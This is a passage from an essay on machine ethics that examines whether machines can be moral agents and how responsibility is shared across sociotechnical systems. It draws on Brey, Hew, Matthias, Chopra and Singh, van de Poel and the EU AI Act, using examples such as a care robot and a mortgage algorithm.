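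The larger worry is about what disappears from view. Suppose that the robot alerts the night desk promptly, nobody answers, and Annie spends the night on the floor. A report written at the level of the robot's behaviour would record that it respected its threshold and was therefore morally good. It wouldn't mention that the service had cut the second night nurse in March. Johnson and Miller don't object to levels of abstraction for other purposes, and an engineer who is measuring response times has no need to know about staffing. When the topic is agency and responsibility, though, they want descriptions that keep a machine "tethered" to the people who make and deploy it. (Johnson and Mario Verdicchio later gave the failure to do so a name, "sociotechnical blindness".)

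Johnson argued in 2006 that untethered descriptions are dangerous because they encourage people to think that technology develops by a logic of its own. In her view, people who believe this are less likely to intervene in its design.

Floridi and Sanders have a reasonable defence. They separated morality from responsibility, so their theory doesn't excuse designers, and a careful reader could call the robot an agent and still ask about the night nurse. Johnson's claim is about how the word "agent" will affect the attention of less careful readers. It's plausible, but it is an empirical claim, and she argues for it in her 2006 paper without testing it.

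In *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents*, Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf compare the user's level of abstraction with the designer's. They imagine a table that controls what an agent does in each state. If the agent can't modify the table, the designer can see that it only carries out instructions, even if it looks independent to a user. They argue that such an agent is not a moral agent and that its designer bears full responsibility for its behaviour. If the agent can modify the table, they argue, the designer still bears some responsibility.

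### Brey's moral factors

If machines aren't moral agents, people still need a way to talk about what machines contribute. In *From Moral Agents to Moral Factors*, Philip Brey (2014) tries to provide one. He judges concepts by their usefulness, so he doesn't ask what a moral agent really is. For him, a good concept draws attention to important things without hiding others.

Brey mainly argues against the view that all artefacts can be moral agents, which he traces to the French sociologist Bruno Latour. Latour observed that a police officer, a road sign and a speed bump can all enforce the same rule about driving slowly past houses. Brey agrees that this is worth noticing, but he thinks that calling the speed bump an agent hides at least two differences between it and the officer. First, the officer has beliefs and intentions that explain what she does, whereas nobody would say that a car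 slowed down because the speed bump intended it to. The traffic planners intended that. Second, people can reason with an officer or ask her to defend her conduct, but they can only change what a speed bump does by rebuilding or removing it.

Brey's alternative is "structural ethics", which studies whole networks of people and things and asks how each part affects the moral outcome. Any part that has such an effect is a "moral factor". Factors can be positive or negative relative to a moral principle, and intentional or accidental. His examples for the principle of safe driving fit in a small table:

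| | Intentional | Accidental |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | A speed bump; a traffic controller | A pothole that makes drivers slow down |
| Negative | Oil that someone spills on purpose; an impostor in police uniform who waves drivers into danger | Oil that someone spills by mistake |

Some moral factors affect outcomes directly, as the oil does, while others affect how people behave, like a dashboard light that flashes until the driver fastens her seat belt.

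With these terms, an investigator can analyse a network, evaluate it, or recommend changes to it. To evaluate how well a camera system in a public square protects privacy, the investigator looks at the cameras and software, the operators and their instructions, the room where the screens are, and whether outsiders can get at the recordings. The remedy might be better software, better training or a lock on a door. Ordinary ethics, which Brey calls individual ethics, still deals with the deliberations and actions of particular people. Only people bear responsibility, and structural ethics helps to divide it among them by showing who contributed what.

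Brey's theory keeps most of what Floridi and Sanders wanted. An investigator can call software a negative moral factor without asking whether it has a mind. Organisations and animals can be moral factors too, so the theory can deal with harms that many parties produce together. It also has a counterpart to their moral threshold, since a factor is positive or negative relative to a stated principle. The difference is that Brey's verdict on the software leads directly to questions about the network, such as who installed the software and what ought to change.

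Classing speed bumps, spilled oil and learning robots together as moral factors loses the distinction that Floridi and Sanders's three properties draw between machines that adapt and those that don't. Brey partly makes up for this with the term "quasi-moral agent", for machines that can deliberate about moral matters but lack free will and the capacity to feel praise or blame. The robot that weighs Annie's health against her wishes might qualify. Johnson's worm-planting program wouldn't, because it adapts without deliberating about anything moral, and Brey has no special term for such a machine. Yet adaptability may be the most important property for an inspector who wants to know which parts of a network need watching after installation.

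Brey's contrast between reasoning with people and rebuilding things has also become less clear since 2014. A user can now argue with a chatbot and sometimes get it to change its answer. This doesn't show that the chatbot deliberates, but conversation no longer reliably distinguishes people from things.

### Hew's criterion

Johnson's argument depends on freedom, which is hard to observe. In *Artificial moral agents are infeasible with foreseeable technologies* (2015), Patrick Hew looks for a test that avoids this problem. He defines a moral agent as one that deserves praise or blame for what it does, and proposes a sufficient condition for something *not* being a moral agent, based on where its rules came from.

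A machine can get its rules from several sources, each of which may have got its own rules from other systems. The machine is not a moral agent if every such chain leads, after a finite number of steps, to a human being who is external to the systems before that person in the chain. The people at the ends of the chains hold all the responsibility for the machine.

A mousetrap is the easiest case. It follows a rule such as "if the pressure on the trigger exceeds the threshold, release the bar". The people who designed, built and set the trap supplied it, so each chain reaches a human at the first step. Hew thinks hardly anyone will dispute that a mousetrap cannot deserve praise, since otherwise any device that reacts to its surroundings could.

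The argument needs one more step for a system that learns. Suppose Annie's robot learns when to remind her. The part that decides about reminders is S, and its rules change from week to week. The learning program that changes them is S′, which stays as its programmer, S″, wrote it. The chain again leads back to a human, so the robot deserves no more praise than the mousetrap. Hew reaches the same result for self-modifying code, evolutionary computing and programs that adapt how they adapt, because in each case he finds a fixed part that does the modifying.

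The apparent conflict between Hew's title and the Andersons' robots is mostly a matter of definition. Hew denies that the robots are moral agents, however well they perform, because people imposed the ethical principle on them. But he means that they deserve no credit. Functional morality requires only that they can register moral considerations and act on them, and his criterion doesn't address whether they can.

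The criterion must also avoid denying moral agency to people. A woman got many of her rules from her parents and teachers, who got theirs from other people. Hew solves this by counting a normal adult among the suppliers of her own rules. One chain of suppliers then runs from her to herself without end, so the criterion no longer applies to her. This gives the right answer, but Hew stipulates it rather than deriving it. Someone who believes that a learning robot also contributes to its own rules, through what it tries and what it happens to encounter, could ask why the robot isn't treated the same way. Hew would reply that the robot's way of learning stays fixed, but a sceptic might say the same of much human learning.

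### Models trained on other models

Developers now train some language models partly on text from other language models. This looks like a problem for Hew's argument, since part of what shapes the new model comes from a machine.

Developers might train a small model on web pages and on answers from a larger model. Training sets the small model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, so the weights can stand in for its rules. One chain goes from the small model to the training program and then to the programmers. Another goes through the web pages to the people who wrote them. A third goes to the larger model, then to that model's own training program and training text, and so eventually to people as well. All the chains end with people, and under the criterion the small model is still not a moral agent.

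Adding generations of machines doesn't help the model's case. Hew considers the suggestion that human responsibility "dwindles away" if a person builds a machine that builds a machine, and so on for a very long time. He first supposes that the final product is a mousetrap. A mousetrap built after a thousand generations of machines is the same object as one built by a carpenter, so the extra generations can't have made it praiseworthy.

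Hew then imagines a machine that makes unpredictable products. Whoever switches it on is responsible for what comes out, because they chose to use it. If they opened the casing and found a long line of machines inside, each of which built the next, it would be odd for that to reduce their responsibility. Hew concedes that this second argument isn't a strict proof, but it applies well to a company that releases a language model. The company can't excuse itself by pointing out how many earlier models contributed to the training text.

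The criterion does not provide a useful list of responsible people. Some of the chains end with the people who wrote the web pages, and no one thinks that someone who posted a recipe online should answer for a chatbot's medical advice. Hew says that dividing responsibility among people is a separate task. This omission matters little for a mousetrap, but a language model's chains end with millions of people, so most of the work of assigning responsibility remains.

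Loops are a more serious difficulty for Hew's criterion, which, as he states it, requires every chain to end at a human. Suppose model A writes training examples for model B, and B writes examples for the next version of A. If the new A is a different system from the old one, the chain runs back through the versions to people. But if A is a single system that persists through retraining, the chain can go from A to B and back to A forever. One such loop would be enough to escape the criterion, and a model that trained on its own answers would escape it even more easily.

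Hew surely did not intend this. He describes a system escaping the criterion by rewriting the mechanism that supplies its rules, until nothing remains that anyone could attribute to a person. He also says that people who train a neural network have supplied its rules. A model that trains on its own answers still learns by a procedure that programmers wrote, in a run that people started. Read this way, the criterion holds for such models because people control the training, whoever or whatever wrote the text. It would become much harder to apply if models wrote the training software for their successors and decided when to run it. Even a model that escaped the criterion would not thereby be a moral agent, since Hew offers a way to disqualify candidates but no way to confirm them.

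### The responsibility gap

If machines can't be responsible, and nobody controls what a learning machine does, there may be no one to hold responsible. Andreas Matthias called this the "responsibility gap" in 2004. He argued that some machines change the rules they act by while they are running, so their makers and operators don't have enough control over them to be fairly blamed for what they do.

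Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons in 2007. He considered whether the programmer, the commanding officer or the machine could be blamed when such a weapon goes wrong, and rejected all three. The more a weapon learns from its surroundings, he argued, the less its choices reflect what the programmers gave it, until they can no longer be held responsible for what it does. Sparrow concluded that using these weapons is unethical.

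Johnson (2014), in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?*, reviews several replies. Santoro and colleagues deny that responsibility always requires control. Under strict liability, for example, a firm may have to pay for harm it could not have prevented. Nagenborg and colleagues argue that answering for dangerous products is part of an engineer's profession. Asaro looks at how product liability and the law of agency might extend to learning machines. Thomas Hellström suggests that robots could themselves be responsible if they responded to praise and blame. Johnson objects that this argument shows only that people may be inclined to treat robots as responsible, not that they would be justified in doing so.

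Her own reply is that the gap, if it ever appears, will result from human choices. Historians and sociologists of technology have found that funders, regulators, manufacturers and the public all influence what engineers build. A 2012 report for the US Department of Defense, for instance, proposed concentrating less on robot autonomy and more on robots that support human decisions. Matthias and Sparrow, by contrast, write as if each technical advance led to the next until machines escaped control.

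Johnson then separates the decision to use a machine that nobody understands or controls from the decision that nobody has to answer for it. People can make the first decision without making the second, because responsibility depends on what they expect of one another, and they can still expect a manufacturer to answer for a product that is hard to predict. *Recommendations for Future Development of Artificial Agents* describes an existing effort in this direction, a set of rules begun by Keith Miller under which everyone who designs, develops or deploys a computing device shares responsibility for it.

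Johnson treats the gap as a worry about future machines, although the passage she quotes from Matthias refers to machines "already in use". The distinction between the two choices has held up better than this part of her paper. Companies have since released language models whose answers nobody can fully predict or explain, so people have made the first choice on a large scale, but they can still refuse to make the second.

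Her reply is weaker against the point about fairness. Matthias was asking whether blame would be just, and a law that makes a company pay for harm it couldn't foresee doesn't make anyone there blameworthy. The worm-planting program from her 2006 paper suggests a better answer. People who release a machine they can't predict may deserve blame for releasing it, even if not for each thing it does afterwards. Hew says much the same in his reply to Matthias, and insists that the choice to use a risky machine belongs to individuals, not to society as a whole.

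This answer covers careless releases better than careful ones. Suppose the home-care service tests its reminder robot for a year and trains all its nurses. The robot then develops a behavior that no reasonable person could have foreseen, and Annie misses a dose of her heart drug. Perhaps nobody deserves blame. But the same could be true if an experienced nurse had made an honest mistake, and in both cases the service could still owe Annie compensation, an explanation and a fix for whatever went wrong.

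## The case for designing the whole system to be ethical

Even if nobody deserves blame when Annie misses a dose of her heart drug, somebody has to find out what went wrong and fix it. The fault may lie in a staffing rule or a contract as easily as in the robot. Some computer scientists therefore want to judge the whole system before they judge any machine or person in it. Chopra and Singh (2018), in *Sociotechnical Systems and Ethics in the Large*, ask whether a sociotechnical system is itself ethical. They think the answer affects whether any person or machine in the system can act ethically.

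### Ethics in the small and in the large

Ethics in the small is about how an individual agent makes decisions. An engineer working at this scale gives a machine beliefs, goals and ethical constraints, and checks that it chooses well. Chopra and Singh mention Louise Dennis and colleagues, who devised a language for ranking ethical requirements and ways to verify that a program always selects the most ethical plan. The robot that weighs Annie's health against her wishes is another example of ethics in the small.

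Chopra and Singh consider such work worthwhile but too narrow. Centuries of moral philosophy have produced several useful principles that conflict with one another, and no agent can compute all the consequences of what it does. They are even more critical of moral dilemmas, and describe studies of people's opinions about them as "little more than parlor games". They point out that driving schools teach pupils to keep their hands on the wheel and stay off the phone, not to resolve trolley problems.

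This comparison is a little unfair, because pupils arrive at a driving school already knowing that a child matters more than a bumper, and a car's software doesn't. (Whether a machine needs something like that knowledge for cases that the rules don't cover is a separate dispute.)

Ethics in the large treats the whole system as the thing to design. Engineers often consider the setting when they build a machine, as when the programmers of a hospital robot read the ward's rules before writing any code. Chopra and Singh want the rules themselves in a form that computers can process, along with a record of what has happened under them. A nurse or the robot could then check whether the pharmacy has kept its promise to restock by six o'clock.

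### From values to norms

The first step is to identify the stakeholders, meaning everyone with an interest in how the system runs. Stakeholders have values, such as safety or privacy, and they negotiate norms to promote them. The same values can lead to different norms, as when two towns that care equally about safety may set different speed limits. The outcome is what happens once people and machines act.

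Chopra and Singh use "norms" to mean prescriptive norms, which are standards for what somebody ought to do. Descriptive norms are what people normally do. If most drivers do 37 miles an hour on a road with a limit of 30, the limit is the prescriptive norm and 37 is the descriptive one.

Their main example is a transport system of driverless vehicles. Its stakeholders include owners, passengers, the public, road authorities, insurers, manufacturers, garages and regulators. Three of their values turn into norms as follows:

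| Value | Type of norm | Who owes what to whom |
|---|---|---|
| Well-being | Permission | The owner lets the manufacturer install updates that improve safety and performance |
| | Commitment | The manufacturer promises the owner to apply every mandated update |
| | Power | The regulator can require the owner to accept an update |
| Safety of people and property | Prohibition | The regulator forbids the owner to operate the car unless it is certified roadworthy |
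| | Commitment | The manufacturer promises the regulator to fit a device that safely disables a car driven for more than an hour without certification |
| | Power | The regulator lets the owner override the device by declaring an emergency |
| Privacy | Permission | The owner lets the manufacturer record operational information |
| | Prohibition | The manufacturer owes it to the owner not to share this information with third parties without consent |

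Each norm specifies who can complain if someone breaks it. An owner whose car never receives a mandated update has a claim against the manufacturer, and the regulator can hold an owner accountable for driving without a certificate.

The norms on safety also show two ways of getting people to comply. The ban on driving an uncertified car is regulation, because the owner can break it and face the consequences. The disabling device is regimentation, in which engineers build a rule into the machinery so that the driver can't choose whether to obey. Regimentation is harder to evade than regulation, but regulation leaves room for judgement and states the correct behaviour openly, while regimentation puts the standard inside a mechanism that few people ever examine. Chopra and Singh think that any real system needs both, and that the hard part is choosing the mixture. The emergency override adds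 some regulation to a regimented device, much as the override in Allen's locked car does.

A system can fail ethically even if everyone obeys its norms. Suppose the manufacturer records passengers' conversations in the car and uses them to choose which advertisements to show them. Chopra and Singh say that this breaks none of the norms, though it plainly violates privacy. The prohibition covers only sharing with third parties, and the manufacturer has kept the recordings to itself. No norm on the list forbids the recording itself. Even if the conversations aren't "operational information", so that the owner never gave permission to record them, a missing permission is different from a prohibition.

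The privacy norms also hold between the owner and the manufacturer, but the car picks up the conversations of passengers. Nobody promised these passengers anything, and they may never have met the owner or the manufacturer. Writing down who owes what to whom makes this kind of omission fairly easy to spot.

### Governance after the first draft

Chopra and Singh expect the first set of norms to be wrong somewhere. Their remedy is governance, the continuing effort by stakeholders to keep norms in line with values. It has three parts:

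- Design: do the norms satisfy the values of all the stakeholders, and did anyone make a proper effort to find out who the stakeholders are?
- Enactment: did everyone behave as expected? Did the manufacturer write the control software to the safety body's standard, did the owner take the car for inspection, and did the garage apply the updates?
- Adaptation: what should change in the light of what happened?

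The eavesdropping car is a failure of design, because the manufacturer did everything the norms required. If it had sold the recordings to an insurer without consent, the failure would have been one of enactment, and the remedy would be to enforce the existing rule. An investigator who confuses the two may punish someone for obeying a bad rule or rewrite a good rule that someone ignored.

Adaptation can spread good behaviour as well as correct bad behaviour. In another of their examples, one model of car handles an unforeseen situation better than its rivals because its control algorithm is more sophisticated. The stakeholders can then add the relevant parts of that algorithm to the safety standard for every car. Similarly, if somebody breaks a norm and this serves the system's values better than obedience would have, stakeholders may make the forbidden behaviour compulsory.

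For this reason, Chopra and Singh don't want a system that makes deviation impossible. They use "autonomy" to mean a participant's freedom to do the unexpected, even in violation of a norm, and not machine autonomy or moral autonomy. They think that too much of this freedom makes a system chaotic and too little makes it tyrannical.

### Accountability and blame

Accountability keeps the freedom to deviate in check. Chopra and Singh describe it as a relation between two parties in which one has the standing to expect certain behaviour from the other and to call on it to explain its conduct. That expectation is a norm, so people who decide who owes what to whom are also designing accountability, whether or not they think of it that way.

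Accountability means having to explain one's actions, and it is easy to confuse with punishment. Chopra and Singh imagine a nurse, Don, who may not give a patient a controlled drug without a doctor's prescription and would lose his bonus if he did. If accountability were only the threat of a penalty, Don could give the drug, forfeit the bonus and owe nobody an explanation. If he gives the drug when the patient's heart is stopping, he may know that nobody will punish him, but he still has to explain what he did, and his explanation may well earn him praise.

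Chopra and Singh's mortgage case separates accountability from blame more fully. The case comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who describe a financial company that uses an algorithm to approve loans. The algorithm doesn't use race as a criterion, yet it increasingly approves white applicants and rejects black applicants, including worthy ones. Bostrom and Yudkowsky use the case to argue that algorithms should be transparent and predictable. Chopra and Singh call the company Finn, the algorithm Algo and the regulator HUD (the initials of the US housing department), and ask what happens once HUD investigates.

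HUD finds the pattern of decisions questionable and calls Finn to account. No one calls Algo to account at any point. Finn explains how Algo works, and HUD concludes that Finn used no criterion related to ethnicity, broke no fair-lending rule, didn't know what Algo would do, and wasn't negligent. HUD therefore absolves Finn of blame. Finn is still accountable throughout, because HUD has the standing to demand an explanation and Finn has to give one.

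Even if Finn is absolved, HUD may rewrite the non-discrimination rules to close the loophole. Finn would then have to change Algo or risk breaking the new rules. HUD may also require financial companies to monitor their outcomes and report every quarter. If HUD can't decide whether the outcome is acceptable, it may impose only the monitoring requirement.

The case depends on what the fair-lending rules prohibit. Chopra and Singh say that Algo's results "fly in the face of" non-discrimination norms, but also that Finn violated none of them. This makes sense only if the rules prohibit the use of race but not unequal results. If the law also prohibited unjustified unequal results, Finn would have broken a norm, though it might still have a good excuse.

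The case also ends with better rules for future applicants but nothing for the families Algo already turned down. Accountability without blame is a sensible response to the responsibility gap, because an investigation can go ahead without a culprit. But the designers would need to add a norm about who compensates the people the system has harmed, which Chopra and Singh don't supply.

### Valjean's loaf

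In Victor Hugo's *Les Misérables*, Jean Valjean steals a loaf of bread to feed his sister's family. Chopra and Singh assume that stealing and letting the family starve are both wrong, so Valjean has no ethical option. They decline to judge him and instead fault the French society of the novel for putting him in this position.

This is a fair verdict on Valjean's France, but it doesn't hold in general. Two patients may need the same donor liver on the same night, even in the best-funded and best-run hospital, and no reform could have spared the surgeon the choice between them. A system is at fault for a quandary only if some feasible arrangement would have avoided it without causing something worse. Such an arrangement probably existed in the novel, since the baker had bread, and poor relief or paid winter work could have fed the children.

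Blaming society also doesn't help Valjean decide what to do that evening. If he could rob either a prosperous baker or a widow with one loaf left, his choice would matter, even though French society would be equally at fault either way. So although we may need to judge the system first, we also have to judge the choices people make within it.

The approach does suggest a better way to treat Valjean after the theft. Hugo's court sentences him to five years of hard labour. A court that separated accountability from blame could have asked him to explain the theft, heard about his sister's seven children, let him go, and then looked into why nobody else was feeding them.

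### When the norms themselves are unjust

The novel is also a problem for Chopra and Singh's claim that the norms of a system are "its ethics for all practical purposes". The norms of Valjean's France prohibited theft and did not require anyone to give his sister's children bread. By those norms he faced no quandary and should have let the children go hungry. A reader who thinks he did face one is relying on a moral view from outside the system.

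In much worse cases from history, clear and well-enforced norms made some people the property of others for centuries. A modern engineer could specify such a system in full, with commitments between traders, powers for owners and prohibitions on the enslaved, and every party with any power might comply. If norms alone determined what is ethical, nobody could say what was wrong with it.

Chopra and Singh can answer this with their definition of an ethical system, which doesn't mention norms. They say a system is ethical at a given time, from the point of view of a set of values, if and only if its outcomes at that time align with those values. The values may be the system's own or come from elsewhere. A country's healthcare system might follow all its own rules and leave people with existing illnesses uninsured, and people who hold other values could still call it unethical. Norms matter because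 they guide action, but they are always open to criticism.

This reply avoids treating existing norms as sacred, but it raises the question of whose values count. Under the definition, two systems can each be ethical by their own values and unethical by the other's. A slave-owning society could count as ethical by its own values, and the definition alone gives no basis for judging an abolitionist's values to be better.

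I think the best response would draw on the design stage of governance, where people have to ask whether they identified and consulted all the stakeholders. Enslaved people have a stake in slavery, and no honest consultation with them would have produced its norms.

This reply brings in a substantive moral principle that the definition doesn't supply, that everyone a system affects should have a say in its norms. But builders of a moral machine face the same problem, because they also have to get its values from somewhere, and they do so with fewer people involved.

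Chopra and Singh seem to have moved towards the more modest position themselves. In the abstract of an earlier draft, they claimed that focusing on systems "avoids the difficult problems of ethics", but in the published abstract they claim only that it provides a basis for tackling them.

### When a system embodies a value

A definition based on outcomes at a particular time has another weakness, which is luck. A fleet of badly designed driverless cars might get through a mild winter without an accident, and its outcomes would align with safety until the first frost. Conversely, van de Poel points out that one fatal accident isn't enough to show that a self-driving car is unsafe, since it may result from misuse or freak circumstances. He therefore distinguishes three things:

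- The intended value is what the designers were aiming for.
- The realised value is what actually comes about in use.
- The embodied value is what the designers aimed for and what proper use brings about because of their design.

A sea dike embodies safety, because engineers designed it to prevent floods and it does. A badly designed pacemaker doesn't embody well-being, even if its designers had good intentions. A bread knife can kill, but it doesn't embody killing, because nobody designed it for that.

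Few sociotechnical systems have a single designer, so van de Poel relaxes the account for whole systems. A system embodies a value if it promotes that value because of the components that people designed to serve it. The other components can be neutral, and not all staff have to share the value. In his sense, a system promotes a value only if following its rules and running its coded norms brings the value about.

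The parts of a system can still conflict. Suppose Annie's robot has a camera, and its software blurs the picture to protect her privacy. The service, worried about falls, tells the night nurse to check the picture every two hours. The nurse skips the checks because they offend her own idea of dignity. The result for Annie depends on the software, the instruction and the nurse, and may be a blurred picture that nobody looks at, so she loses some privacy and is no safer.

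Van de Poel's distinction helps to identify which repair is needed. If the design would work when used properly, changing how people use it may be enough. If even proper use wouldn't achieve the intended value, as with a picture too blurred to show a fall, the design has to change. And if the system has an effect that nobody considered, the designers may have to add a new value to their aims. His example is a recommender system that unintentionally traps its users in filter bubbles. Nobody designed it for disrespect or untruth, so he doesn't say that it embodies them. But once the harm is systematic, the designers have a duty to redesign the system, even if they didn't intend the harm.

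Artificial agents make this harder because they adapt. An agent that embodies a value at first may change its behaviour until it no longer promotes that value, which van de Poel calls "disembodying" the value. He recommends continuous human monitoring and suggests that designers might make some coded norms unchangeable. He also thinks it may sometimes be better to embed values in the norms governing artificial agents than in the agents themselves.

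Van de Poel's account judges a system by what would happen if everyone followed its rules, so a care service could embody safety even if nobody followed them. Chopra and Singh avoid this problem by looking at outcomes, but outcomes can depend on luck, which van de Poel's attention to design corrects for. An inspector would therefore do well to check both the design and the outcomes.

### Providers and deployers under the EU AI Act

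The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, similarly divides duties among the parties. Its strictest general requirements cover "high-risk" systems. A provider develops such a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses it professionally. A company like Finn that builds its own algorithm and uses it on customers would be both provider and deployer.

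Providers must ensure that the system meets the Act's requirements, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 16*. Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 6 — 49)* lists further duties, including running a quality management system, keeping documentation and logs, and having the system assessed for conformity before it goes on the market. *Article 16* also requires providers to take corrective action when necessary and to demonstrate that the system conforms if a national authority makes a reasoned request. This last duty is accountability in Chopra and Singh's sense, because the authority can demand an account before anyone has shown that the provider did something wrong.

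The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out deployers' own duties in full. They must follow the instructions for use, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and keep any logs they control for at least six months. If they use certain high-risk systems to make or assist decisions about people, they must inform those people. They must also monitor how the system operates. If they have reason to think that using it as instructed may create a risk of the kind the Act defines, they must inform the provider or distributor and the authorities, and suspend its use. So a deployer can't defend a harmful outcome by saying it followed the instructions, and the Act can address at least some outcomes that break no rule.

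The European Commission's *Article 14* describes two kinds of measures for human oversight, those the provider builds into the system and those the provider specifies for the deployer to carry out. These match regimentation and regulation only roughly, because a person still decides whether to press a built-in stop button.

None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards were late and national authorities were slow to set up bodies and procedures for checking compliance. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. The National Law Review notes that the Annex III uses include credit assessment, so a European Finn would have until December 2027.

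Systems already in use before those dates are exempt from the duties unless their design changes significantly, but providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The exemption is odd from the standpoint of system design, because changes in the staff, the instructions or the applicants may change the outcomes even when the software stays the same.

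The law would treat a European Finn somewhat differently from how HUD treated the original. According to VDE, a German engineering association, a bank that uses AI to check creditworthiness must assess the effect on fundamental rights. But the European Commission's text lets financial institutions meet the duty to monitor by following the internal governance rules of financial services law, so the quality of the monitoring depends heavily on how good those rules are.

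The 2026 amendment also deals with a problem that would arise with HUD's quarterly reports, which is that a lender with no data on race can't easily tell whether its algorithm disadvantages one race. The European Union already allowed providers of high-risk systems to process sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias, in exceptional cases and under strict safeguards. It has now extended this permission to deployers, reasoning that they can also cause bias. For example, a fair algorithm can produce unfair results if a branch manager overrules it only for his friends.

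The duty of human oversight may be the hardest to enforce. Chopra and Singh want norms clear enough that people won't dispute whether somebody has kept them. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that traditional compliance testing can't easily deal with a requirement such as keeping overseers aware of their tendency to rely too much on the machine. An inspector can confirm that a loan officer took a course on this tendency, but it's much harder to check whether she remembers it when she has sixty files to clear. The deployer also controls her workload, which a warning from the provider can't reduce.

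### Systems that contain AI agents

The case for starting with the system now also applies to AI agents that plan and carry out long tasks with little human input. In *Socio-technical aspects of Agentic AI*, Donta, Saleh and colleagues (2026) argue that algorithms, data, organisational practices, regulation and social norms jointly produce the behaviour of such agents. Most of the 2025 surveys they reviewed concentrate on architecture and applications, and those that discuss ethics or governance seldom connect it to technical design decisions. In one of these surveys, Miehling and colleagues argue that researchers should understand agentic AI through systems theory rather than through the capabilities of isolated models.

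This work shows that interest in the approach is growing, but it isn't evidence that the approach produces better outcomes. Donta and colleagues analyze existing research, and Chopra and Singh's paper is conceptual. Neither paper compares a system with carefully designed norms against one that relies on well-behaved agents.

Chopra and Singh's framework suits these agents unusually well because it grew out of research on organisations of software agents. In their terms, a program represents a "principal", a person or organisation that has made commitments and can answer for them. Suppose a couple's AI assistant applies to Finn for a mortgage. Finn's agent asks a third company's agent to value the house, that agent undervalues it because of the neighbourhood, and the application is refused. Each agent may have done its job as its maker intended. The couple can still call on Finn to explain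 the refusal, and Finn can call on the valuer, as long as somebody wrote those commitments down.

Detailed logs would help, but Chopra and Singh warn against mistaking traceability for accountability. If Alice gets Bob to break a rule on her behalf, the records may show only Bob's action, but Alice is still accountable for it. A hospital is accountable for a leak of patient records even if nobody can trace the attacker. By the same reasoning, Finn would still have to answer the couple's questions even if another company's agent was shown to have made the mistake, or if the records of the agents' exchange had disappeared.

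Regulators are only beginning to sort such systems into categories. The European Union's 2026 amendment includes a list of codes that specify which types of AI an assessment body may examine. "Agentic AI" falls under the code for emerging technologies that no other code covers. That code concerns the type of technology, but the couple's problem arose between three organisations, whose agents might each have passed inspection separately.

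The commitments are harder to write down in advance when an agent can choose its own helpers. Finn's agent might find a cheaper valuer and send the couple's file to that company, which has promised Finn nothing. Finn could forbid its agent to share a file with any company that hasn't first agreed to explain its valuations, and have engineers build that rule into the software that sends the files.

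## Does increasing automation call for moral agents?

According to the argument from increasing automation, we should build machines that respond to moral value because more and more machines act unsupervised. Even if all the argument's premises are true, they support only the weaker conclusion that people need some protection from such machines and that somebody should put it somewhere in the system. There are many ways to do this, and some don't require a machine to weigh anything. For example, Finn can stop its agent from sending files to companies that have promised nothing.

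The stronger conclusion requires one more premise, that no other protection would work as well without unacceptable drawbacks. Advocates of the argument seldom state this premise, and much of the debate about moral machines is about whether it is true.

### The missing premise and its rivals

Suppose a restaurant triples the number of meals it serves. Diners with allergies are now at greater risk, and the owner should act before one of them falls ill. That doesn't mean the cooks should study immunology, since she could instead buy separate chopping boards, take nuts off the menu or have the waiters ask about allergies. The growth in orders is a reason to act, but she has to compare the remedies to decide what to do.

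Moral machines have at least four rivals:

- Limiting use. A care service can let its robots handle vitamins and leave heart drugs to the nurses. The cost is whatever good the robots would have done with the heart drugs.
- Slowing decisions. A card company can hold an odd purchase for ten minutes while it texts the cardholder. This fails when the delay itself does the harm.
- Safe stops. A lift with a fault can stop at the nearest floor and open its doors. A car that stops dead in the fast lane endangers everyone behind it.
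- Human review. A person can check a decision before it takes effect, or soon enough afterwards to reverse it. Reviewers cost money, get tired and can't keep up with a machine that acts in a tenth of a second.

A designer can combine these, and can add a moral machine to any of them. None has to be perfect, since a moral machine wouldn't be perfect either. The premise may also hold for only some machines, so it needs testing task by task.

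Fossa objects that few people would want machines that freeze when a moral question comes up. That objection looks weaker in this light, because its force depends on how often the machines freeze. A reminder robot that refers one dose in a hundred to a nurse still handles the other ninety-nine by itself.

### Inevitable if people automate

In *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018) deny that moral machines are inevitable. If they were, there would be no need to compare remedies. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins examine six reasons that machine ethicists have given for building such machines, and suspect that the reasons sound convincing mainly because they depend on one another, as in the argument that robots are inevitable and could hurt people, and therefore should be moral.

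Van Wynsberghe and Robbins criticize the roboticist Matthias Scheutz, who holds that any ordinary decision can become morally charged if a robot's action or inaction could harm somebody. They reply that this would make factory robots moral agents, since they have already killed people. If harm includes the misuse of personal data, the same would be true of any internet-connected television, fridge or kettle. They point out that a therapy dog could hurt the frail people it works with, yet its trainers make it safe and reliable without expecting it to reason about ethics. Corti, the emergency-call program, likewise works in a morally charged setting without a moral role, and people don't have to give it one.

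Formosa and Ryan give the fullest reply in *Making Moral Machines*. They agree that a toaster only has to be safe and reliable, but that doesn't show that no dangerous machine should be a moral agent. They think self-driving cars are an exception because a car in an emergency has no time to consult anyone.

Michael and Susan Anderson reply, in Poulsen and colleagues, that a need for machine ethics is bound to arise because engineers are already developing machines that function on their own and whose actions matter ethically. They say this is what they meant by calling moral machines inevitable, not the claim their critics attack. Neely adds that the need could be avoided only if development stopped abruptly somewhere between the toaster and general AI, which she finds implausible.

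These replies make a good case that automation will increase, but the need for moral machines still depends on which tasks people choose to automate and where. If people automate a task in a setting where the machine will face moral problems, and nobody can deal with those problems beforehand or in time, the machine will have to. People may decide that driverless trains are fine on a fenced line and that no machine should decide whom to shoot. The discussion should therefore begin with the areas of use and then turn to what a machine in each area would have to be able to do.

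Sison and Redín (2021) make the same point in *A neo-aristotelian perspective on the need for artificial moral agents (AMAs)*. They observe that the existence of landmines doesn't oblige any government to lay them. Governments could also pass laws that keep people in control of cars, weapons and hospital robots. They cite Uber's and Lyft's sales of their self-driving businesses as evidence that the pressure to automate was easing. That evidence is now out of date, since Waymo's driverless cars carry paying passengers in several American cities. Still, those cars needed permission from public authorities, who could have refused it.

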